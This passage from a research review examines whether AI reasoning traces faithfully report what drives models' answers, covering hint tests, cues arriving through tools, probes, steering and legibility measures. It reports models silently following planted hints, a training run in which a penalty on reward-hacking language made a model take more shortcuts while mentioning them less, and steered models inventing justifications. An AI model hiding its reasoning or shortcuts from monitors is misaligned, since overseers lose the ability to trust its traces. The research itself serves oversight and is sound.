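| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when scored by keywords and panel, but seventh when Claude is the judge. For the professor hint, the overall mention rate is 97.3% with keywords and 53.9% with Claude as the judge, probably because many traces name the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A mention rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies what it counted.

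DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is nearly twice the rate that Chen, Benton and colleagues found. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to its more explicit hints, its broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The number of active parameters per token explained almost none of the variation between models (R² = 0.07).

How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Claude judged that traces acknowledged an answer from unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but a claim that the model had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. The second figure may be too low, because the study asked each question only once without a hint and describes no correction for chance switches. A sixth hint, which only reordered the options, led to 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "previous answer" hint also happened by chance, the corrected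 rate would be about 50%. This estimate is rough because reordering may itself influence a model, but it suggests that chance explains only part of the difference between the two hints.

Other tests rank the hints differently. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged leaked answers 1% to 3% of the time on one dataset, compared with 17% to 47% for hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people. No rule yet reliably predicts which influences a trace will leave out.

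Users who see only the final answer learn much less. *Lie to Me* counted keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found hint words in the trace but not in the answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. Final answers are usually short and leave out most of the trace, so these results don't show that models treat hints differently from other reasons, although *Lie to Me* interprets the gap as systematic suppression.

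### A study with a different denominator

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate. Mehta ran 9,154 trials with 11 models, including follow-up experiments, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta concludes that about four in five influences go unreported.

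However, the 20.7% includes trials in which the hint had no visible effect. In one trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. This counts as a failure to acknowledge the hint, although the model didn't follow it.

The paper's outcome counts allow a better estimate. In 382 of 3,819 trials (10%), the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. These trials include both the ordinary prompt and a version that told models someone was monitoring their reasoning. Some of the 382 answers may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. The main experiment did not ask the questions without hints, so its results don't show how many.

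Telling models about the monitoring made little difference, with a mention rate of 21.8% (p = 0.38). Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but with this instruction they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. That figure is doubtful because the software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice", so "I notice no hints" would count as reporting a hint. Mehta acknowledges that nobody checked the software's labels by hand.

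The instruction may also have made the models easier to mislead. In a follow-up experiment, they chose the hinted answer 53.2% of the time with the instruction and 29.5% without it. The questions may have differed between the two conditions, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the increase.

### Cues that arrive through tools

When a model acts as an agent, a cue may reach it through an email or document it retrieves with a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether receiving a cue this way affects what the trace includes. Their dataset, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 prompts with cues and 100 without. The questions have no single right answer. One is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue might indicate that the user is liberal or conservative.

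The same text appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. It also comes in two forms, a summary that states the preference and raw material, such as a browsing history, that only implies it. The researchers don't count a passing mention. A trace has to record a decision to adapt the answer to the preference. They report three rates:

- the cue-following rate (CFR), the share of answers that take the side the cue favours
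- the verbalised commitment rate (VCR), the share of those answers whose trace records the decision
- the unverbalised adoption rate, UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

For example, if half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of the traces for those answers record the decision to follow it, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow the cue without recording that decision in the trace.

All 15 open models, with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, recorded the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also recorded it more often when the cue stated the preference directly than when it was raw material. Raw material is harder to interpret, but the difference remained among cues that the models had rated as about equally clear.

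OLMo's 77-point gap looks worse than it is because the model seldom followed cues from tools. The gaps in silent adoption between the two sources were smaller, from 3 to 21 points, but every model still did worse with tools.

Chance agreement is also a problem here. Every scenario has cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match half of them. The average cue-following rates were between 43% and 58%. To limit the problem, Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue. Some answers may still have matched the cue by coincidence, in which case there was no decision to follow the cue for the trace to record. If cues from tools have less influence, coincidences make up a larger share of the matches, which would lower the VCR for tools and could explain part of the gap.

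Instructing models in the system prompt to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. The gap in silent adoption narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because they silently adopted cues in the user's message more often.

The absolute rates again depended on the judge. GPT-5.6-Luna counted more decisions as recorded than Claude Haiku 4.5 did for every model, but the main findings held with both judges. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses the same dataset, and its rates are deliberately conservative because its rubric counts any uncertain case as unreported.

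### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Hint tests are somewhat artificial, since few real questions come with a wrong answer attributed to a professor. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unreported influences on models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" One answer should be yes and the other no. If a model regularly gives the same answer to both and justifies it each time, something other than the stated reasons is probably affecting the answer.

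In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no, arguing that the comparison means little for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

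The dataset has 4,834 such pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. To exclude random mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to that whole group of questions, such as those comparing the lengths of books, leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
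3. It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a budget of 64,000 tokens. On some questions it had declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, it wrote a longer trace and invented reasons for an answer.

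The paired test's low rates are compatible with the hint tests' results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out about 75% of the hints that changed its answers, a figure that excludes hints with no effect. The paired test's rate is a share of all questions, most of which may involve no strong bias, and the test's strict conditions miss weaker biases. A model could therefore have a very low rate of contradictions and still rarely disclose the influences on its answers.

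The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a model is biased towards yes or no and then generates reasons to support that answer. A different wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts, in which case the trace could accurately reflect how it reached its answer. In many of the unfaithful pairs, the model did change its facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates. The researchers favour the first explanation because the changes were systematic and probes could partly predict the bias before the trace began.

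### Unfaithful or incomplete

Barez and colleagues argue from evidence like this that a trace alone does not explain how a model reached its answer. They require a faithful trace to be complete, so a trace that omits a hint that changed the answer is unfaithful by their definition. They accept that such a trace can still be informative.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. On their view, any short account of a network's parallel computation has to leave something out, and leaving out a hint doesn't make the stated reasons false. They support the argument with three kinds of evidence, mainly from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

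First, they applied other tests to traces that had failed the hint test. In many settings, replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%. In those cases, the trace affected the answer even though it omitted the hint. But where replacing the trace changed only 20% of answers, the other 80% of traces failed both tests.

Second, they asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Suppose n sampled answers to a question switch to the hinted option, and c of their traces mention the hint. Their metric, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it:

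faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the result is averaged over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the other two hints, an answer in the metadata and black squares marking the answer, more samples made little difference for any of the three models. For the larger reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the score rose with more samples under each of the three hints.

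The 90% could arise even if few traces mention the hint. If 8 of 64 traces mention it, faithful@16 is about 91%, but the rate for a single trace is 12.5%. An overseer who reads one trace would miss the hint seven times out of eight. The larger budget consisted of more traces, not longer ones, so the result doesn't show that a lack of space caused the omissions.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for metadata and black squares are evidence against random variation as the explanation, because random mentions should increase similarly for every hint. But random variation can also produce this pattern if some hints are mentioned more often than others to begin with. The chance of at least one mention in 16 traces is 89% if each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, but less than 2% if each has a 0.1% chance.

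Errors by the judge may also have inflated the scores. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Each additional sample adds another chance of a false detection, so faithful@k can rise even if no trace mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their other tests on traces with no hint words and reached the same conclusions, but this check did not cover faithful@k.

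The third kind of evidence, causal mediation analysis, is stronger. It separates the hint's effect through the trace from its effect by other routes. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the trace written without the hint, and cₕ a trace written with it that never mentions it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

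Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when the prompt has no hint and the trace was written without one. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping that trace raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Leaving the hint out of the prompt but using the trace the model wrote with the hint raises the probability from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. In this example, the hint affects the answer more through the trace than directly.

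With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata was negative, meaning the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

These results refute the claim that traces that don't mention the hint are always written after the model has settled on its answer and have no effect on it. But they don't show that such traces give the real reasons for the answer. A hint could lead the model to write a one-sided argument for C, and that argument could then make the model more likely to choose C, just as injected thoughts changed answers in other experiments. The hint's indirect effect through the trace would be large, but a reader couldn't tell why the argument was one-sided.

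Both sides agree that traces often omit a decisive hint, and part of their dispute is over whether to call this unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that a failed hint test is not enough to dismiss the rest of the trace. Barez and colleagues respond that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous, which is a reasonable concern but does not answer the objection to the measure. Their practical conclusion still holds, because someone who relies on a trace to learn what influenced a decision can be misled by an omission whether or not we call it unfaithfulness.

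### A penalty that reached the trace

Training can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

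*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run that hid the traces from the grading process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it involves only two runs.

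If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. The much larger drop in hacking terms suggests that the remaining discussions also became less explicit. A monitor that searched for those terms would have flagged fewer cases even as the number of shortcuts rose.

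## Comparing the trace with activity inside the model

In hint tests and editing tests, researchers change a model's input text and look at the text it produces. If they have the model's weights, they can also record its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token, and compare these with the trace as the model writes it.

### Three ways to read activations

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers run a model on many questions, save the activations x at one position, such as the last token before the trace, and note which answer the model eventually gave. They then fit a small classifier, usually a weighted sum:

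P(yes) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w and b are the fitted weights, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the answers to new questions, the activations at that position contained information about the answer. Probes are often evaluated by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

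The main danger is that a probe can find information the model never uses. In the shop problem, a probe could probably detect from the activations at "80" that the number is even, but no step of the solution requires this. A probe can also do part of the computation itself. If the activations contain a 2 and a 3, a flexible classifier can learn to add them and output 5 before the model has computed it. A probe may also pick up only the words of the trace, the problem Li and colleagues encountered. For this reason, *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a match at the end of a trace doesn't show that the stated reason came first.

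A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at arbitrary points in long traces. Ordinary probes, which use one token at a time, did little better than chance, but probes that could combine information from all the tokens so far succeeded on the same models.

To check whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers can steer it. They take the average activation in "yes" cases, subtract the average in "no" cases, and add a multiple of the difference v to the activation h while the model runs:

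h′ = h + αv

If pushing the model's activations in one direction turns "no" answers into "yes", and an equally large push in an unrelated direction doesn't, the model probably uses information represented along the first direction. However, a strong push can put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

The second tool, circuit tracing, follows causes from one part of the network to the next. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a "replacement model", whose components approximate parts of the original network but are easier to interpret. These components contain features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers can then graph which features activated which others on the way to the output.

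*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a simple case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The graph describes the replacement model, which can differ from the original, so it is only a hypothesis about one prompt until an intervention like this one confirms it.

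The third group of tools turns activations into words. One of these is the Jacobian lens, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a tiny change to an activation affects the final layer (L) at the same position t and later positions t′, averaged over ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of Σ ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}, summed over t′ ≥ t

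Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's output layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Because J_ℓ is an average, it can misrepresent an unusual computation. The method also yields only single tokens, which can't express a plan or a relationship well.

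Activation Oracles, which Anthropic presented in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. Their answers are easy to read, but a language model can also produce a plausible answer by guessing from the context, so these answers need the same checks as a written reasoning trace.

### How Claude added two numbers

In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it had to answer immediately. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a result near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

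The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method is correct, but the traced circuit contained nothing like it.

Anthropic's explanation is that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to find its own way of doing the calculations. The model's self-description was therefore a typical account of addition, not a report on its own activations. This is also evidence that describing a procedure and carrying it out can involve separate mechanisms, at least for a single sum, and it is better evidence than Zhang's clusters of sentences.

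The case is much weaker evidence about multi-step traces, because Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to it. The steps in a trace come before the answer. If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used that carried 1. A trace can also be faithful about its main steps without mentioning the parallel paths inside each sum.

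Anthropic also examined longer traces, with mixed results. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, where Claude's internal features matched the intermediate step in its text. In another problem, a user suggested an answer to a calculation that Claude couldn't easily do, and Claude worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

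### When the answer forms

If a probe can read the final answer from the model's activations before the trace begins, the trace may only justify an answer the model has already computed. If the answer becomes readable only as the model writes the trace, the written steps are more likely to have helped produce it.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found the second pattern. They tested nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on problems like "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The prompt included three worked examples with written steps, and the models solved nearly all the problems. The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position and layer on 10,000 problems and tested each one on 2,000 others. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising sums.

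Before the trace began, the best probes read the value of B correctly 29% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, and the value of A only 18% to 26%. Once it had begun, the best probes read both values correctly at least 93% of the time. Accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text.

Kudo and colleagues also copied activations from one problem into another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Activations copied from the trace often changed the answer in this way, but those copied from the question had little effect. But they kept the text of the trace fixed, so the question could no longer affect the answer by changing the steps. The result shows that the final answer depended on the written steps, but it doesn't show how the model produced those steps.

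Boppana and colleagues got different results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. They used three methods to predict the model's final answer from each point in a trace:

- a probe read the activations so far
- the model itself had to answer immediately
- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, or said that it didn't yet point to one

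On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the first two methods were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in the answer was over 90% from the beginning, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout the trace.

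On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the benchmarks differed much less, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. The measure also has a built-in bias. A probe that is already nearly perfect can't improve, so the gap then reflects only how fast the monitor improves.

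Some of the reasoning in traces on easy questions was genuine. Steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in the high-confidence MMLU traces as in the other MMLU traces (2.0% of steps, against 4.5%). In one of those other traces, the probe's prediction was at first the answer that would be right in Python 2, but it changed at about the point where R1 noted that the question was about Python 3. However, the timing of such steps was not consistently related to shifts in the probe's confidence across models and datasets.

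Some decisions may form before the model writes the first word of its trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions about whether to call an outside tool, such as a weather service. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests. Just before the trace, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way through the trace, then rose to almost 100% by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time, so the trace may have changed some decisions.

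Steering towards or away from a tool call changed between 11% and 79% of decisions at the strongest setting, while steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was the volume control, and that it should set the volume to 100.

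Such justifications were common when steering induced a tool call. On one set of requests, two model judges classified 58 of Qwen's 62 induced calls the same way. Of those 58, 53 had traces containing invented facts or intentions that supported the call, and five had traces in which an obstacle was acknowledged and dismissed.

These results show that a model can write a fluent argument for a choice that its trace didn't produce. They don't show that models normally make the choice before writing the trace, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote. The probe scores may also be high because some requests came with no tools. A probe that detected this could predict many decisions without detecting any commitment by the model. The main results don't include a comparison with a classifier given only the prompt.

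*Why2Speak* compared the trace with internal activity in a model that could act or abstain, and found that the decision came late. A classifier that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.631. Probes of the model's internal activity scored about the same for the first three-quarters of the trace, at 0.64 to 0.68, then reached 0.976 at the very end. That final score could partly come from a conclusion already written in the trace, so it is better evidence of when the decision became readable than of what caused it.

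### Whether difficulty explains the difference

Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model settles easy questions early and works out hard ones in its trace. The contrast between their two sets of questions and their comparison of R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs both support this. On MMLU, at the start of the trace, probes read the answer more accurately in larger models, for which the questions were presumably easier.

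Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a more direct test in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. On four tasks, they measured how much a trace helped and how well a probe could predict the answer before the trace. The table shows their results averaged over five small models not specially trained for reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Probe AUROC before the trace |
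|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether social behaviour is acceptable | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The probes were nearly perfect on the two tasks where the trace made little difference, and weakest on logical deduction, where it helped most. But the trace helped almost as much with sports, and the probes did well there too. Within logical deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its trace, 24 points, and had the highest probe score, 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.688.

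A probe may score low on a weak model because the model's answers are partly random. Cox and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, and no probe can predict a choice that depends on chance. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the model worked out the answer in its trace.

Difficulty also can't easily explain the arithmetic results. In Kudo and colleagues' simplest problems, such as "A=1+B, B=2; A=?", the model only has to add two single digits. Qwen2.5-7B can probably do this in one forward pass, yet the best probe read A correctly only 36% of the time before the trace and 100% afterwards. The worked examples may have mattered, because they showed the model that it could do the sum later. In another version, the problem included a value that the answer didn't depend on, and probes never read that value correctly more than 44% of the time. The models may not compute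 a value until they need it.

So whether a model *can* answer without a trace and whether it *has* answered before writing one are separate questions. The kind of task probably matters too. Most early answers came on questions that a model can settle by recognising something, such as a familiar fact or a missing tool, while the clearest late answers came on calculations whose steps build on each other. To separate the effect of task type from that of difficulty, researchers would need to probe the same model, with the same prompt format, on calculations it can solve directly and calculations it can't.

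A model can also lean strongly towards an answer early on and still change it to follow the trace. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted a misleading trace on the anachronism task, every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though probes could predict the original answers almost perfectly.

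The rest of the trace may still be useful after an early answer, since the model may be checking that answer. But much of the text adds little to accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe was 95% confident on MMLU, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy, so even traces on hard questions often continued after the probe could detect the answer.

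### Comparing the readout with the words

A probe for the model's upcoming answer tests only one claim about a trace. Wang and colleagues try to compare the whole trace with the model's internal activity. Their method, VERITAS, divides each trace into five equal parts and uses the Jacobian lens to describe the activations at each layer in each part.

The method starts with pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. For each layer and part, it subtracts the average unfaithful activation from the average faithful one and finds the words whose lens directions best match the difference. On one dataset, these words included "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new trace, the method records how strongly the activations match such words, where in the network they match, and how the match changes from one part or layer to the next. A simple classifier then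 labels the trace faithful or unfaithful.

On one dataset, the match with these words peaked around layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B for faithful traces and near layer 17 for unfaithful ones. Wang and colleagues also translated the trace's own words into the same form. The translated words followed the internal readout more closely in faithful traces, particularly near the end.

Wang and colleagues fed finished traces into Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activations as those models read them. Other models had written most of the traces, so the readout can show how Qwen responds to a trace by GPT-4o-mini, for example, but not what GPT-4o-mini computed while writing it. A close match between the readout and the words is also less surprising when the activations come from reading those words.

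The method still predicted the labels better than the alternatives, with a balanced accuracy of 0.743 averaged over five datasets and both models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 0.5. The best alternative for each model scored about 0.65. The paper's abstract reports a 28.4% gain over a language model that judges the text, but its table gives that judge an average of 0.538, so the gain is 20.5 points, or 38%. Either way, the judge is a weak baseline, because the judges were small models that did little better than guessing.

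The classifier kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy when Wang and colleagues tested it on a new dataset without retraining. These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing already scores 0.5. For Qwen, balanced accuracy fell from about 0.72 to 0.64, so the classifier lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

### Labels from the text alone

What the classifier has learned depends on what "faithful" means in its training data. Four of the five datasets come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which contains over 1,000 traces by Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biology.

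Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each trace by reading it. They looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps don't properly connect to the question or the answer. The most common specific signs recorded were skipped steps (24% of all signs) and selective explanations (20%).

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning path, and use these visible signs as a substitute. The signs are a poor measure of whether a trace matches that path. A trace may skip a step because the model did that step in one forward pass, in which case the gap accurately shows where the writing stopped. A trace with no gaps may justify an answer that was fixed from the start, as R1's traces on easy questions seem to. Jacovi and Goldberg raise this objection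 to human ratings of faithfulness, and it applies to expert raters too.

The two annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.81 and 0.97. But they discussed their disagreements, refined the categories together and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their high agreement therefore shows that they applied the same rules, but it is little evidence of whether those rules detect unfaithfulness.

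The labels also correlate somewhat with whether the answer was right. The annotators called 204 of the 393 traces with wrong answers unfaithful (52%), compared with 185 of the 790 with right answers (23%). Traces with wrong answers may be less faithful, or a visible error may have made them look unfaithful.

*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that would make such labels less misleading. It separates causal faithfulness, the usual sense of the term, from "observable faithfulness", which a trace has if its reasoning is valid, fits the evidence and leads to the answer given. The paper aims only for observable faithfulness and measures it with *FaithCoT-Bench*, which is a fair use of the labels. There is no more reason to think that a detector trained on the same labels measures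 causal faithfulness, even if its inputs come from inside a network.

The labels in Wang and colleagues' fifth dataset, BonaFide, have a stronger basis, because its traces all come from questions with a misleading hint and end in the hinted answer. A trace is labelled faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The label concerns a known influence, but a reader can still assign it from the text. One would expect words such as "text" and "provided" when a trace discusses something in the prompt, so the classifier may be detecting the acknowledgement itself. A better test would be to find the hint's influence in the activations of the model that wrote the trace, including when the trace doesn't acknowledge it.

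### How reliable the tools are now

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team was shifting its focus to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

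Translating activations into text is working better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. The team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer's admission that its own tools fall short is more credible than a claim of success would be, but the team doesn't give an error rate.

The shift is partly due to traces becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites the lower monitorability of GPT-6 Astra. This makes internal readouts more useful but harder to check. If a readout contains a plan that doesn't appear in the trace, it may have detected hidden reasoning or it may be wrong, and researchers can't tell which from the trace. To measure how often each happens, they need cases where they planted the cause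 of the model's behaviour themselves.

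## Whether a reader can follow and use the trace

Most people who oversee a model have neither its weights nor the time to edit its traces. They read the trace and infer what the model did. This works only if they can follow the trace and what they infer is true.

### Ratings of legibility

The simplest way to measure legibility is to have someone rate it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro give each trace two scores from 0 to 4. "Legibility" is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. "Coverage" is whether the trace contains every step that person would need to reach the answer. The instructions to Gemini included examples about a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, where the model correctly answers that the long side is 5:

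| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A full calculation that names Pythagoras' theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| A dreamlike story about clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| The full calculation, then a false "correction" that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers scored only correct answers to difficult questions, where the model probably needed its trace. All five models they tested averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and at least 95% for coverage.

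A trace can get full marks on these scores even when a reader can't tell how the model chose its answer. In the last row of the table, the trace ends at 2.92 and the model answers 5, but the trace gets full marks because the necessary reasoning is in it somewhere. Coverage can also be perfect when the trace is incomplete, for example when a professor's hint leads a model to the right answer and the trace argues for that answer without mentioning the professor.

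The rater is also a strong model, used in place of a person. Emmons and colleagues confirmed that its scores fell when they scrambled traces or removed steps, but they didn't compare its scores with a large set of human ratings. A strong model may easily follow a leap in reasoning that a human reader couldn't follow.

### Whether a weaker model can continue the trace

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used several specific measures of legibility instead of an overall rating. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Three of the measures cover features that tire a reader: length, redundancy (the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one) and backtracking (the number of steps that reverse or abandon a line of thought).

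A trace that consists only of "the answer is 5" does very well on all three. The researchers therefore added transfer utility, which measures how much a trace helps a weaker model. They gave two small models the first 2% of a trace, then the first 4% and so on, and had them continue to an answer. First-order transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy over all these cutting points. Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly their first successes are spread along the trace:

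second-order utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log n

Here h(x) is the share of traces on which the small model first succeeds at cutting point x, and n is the number of cutting points. If every trace revealed the answer in its first sentence, first-order utility would be high but second-order utility would be close to zero.

The table gives each model's rank, with 1 the best. For length, redundancy and backtracking, less is better.

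| Model | Accuracy | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking | First-order transfer | Second-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
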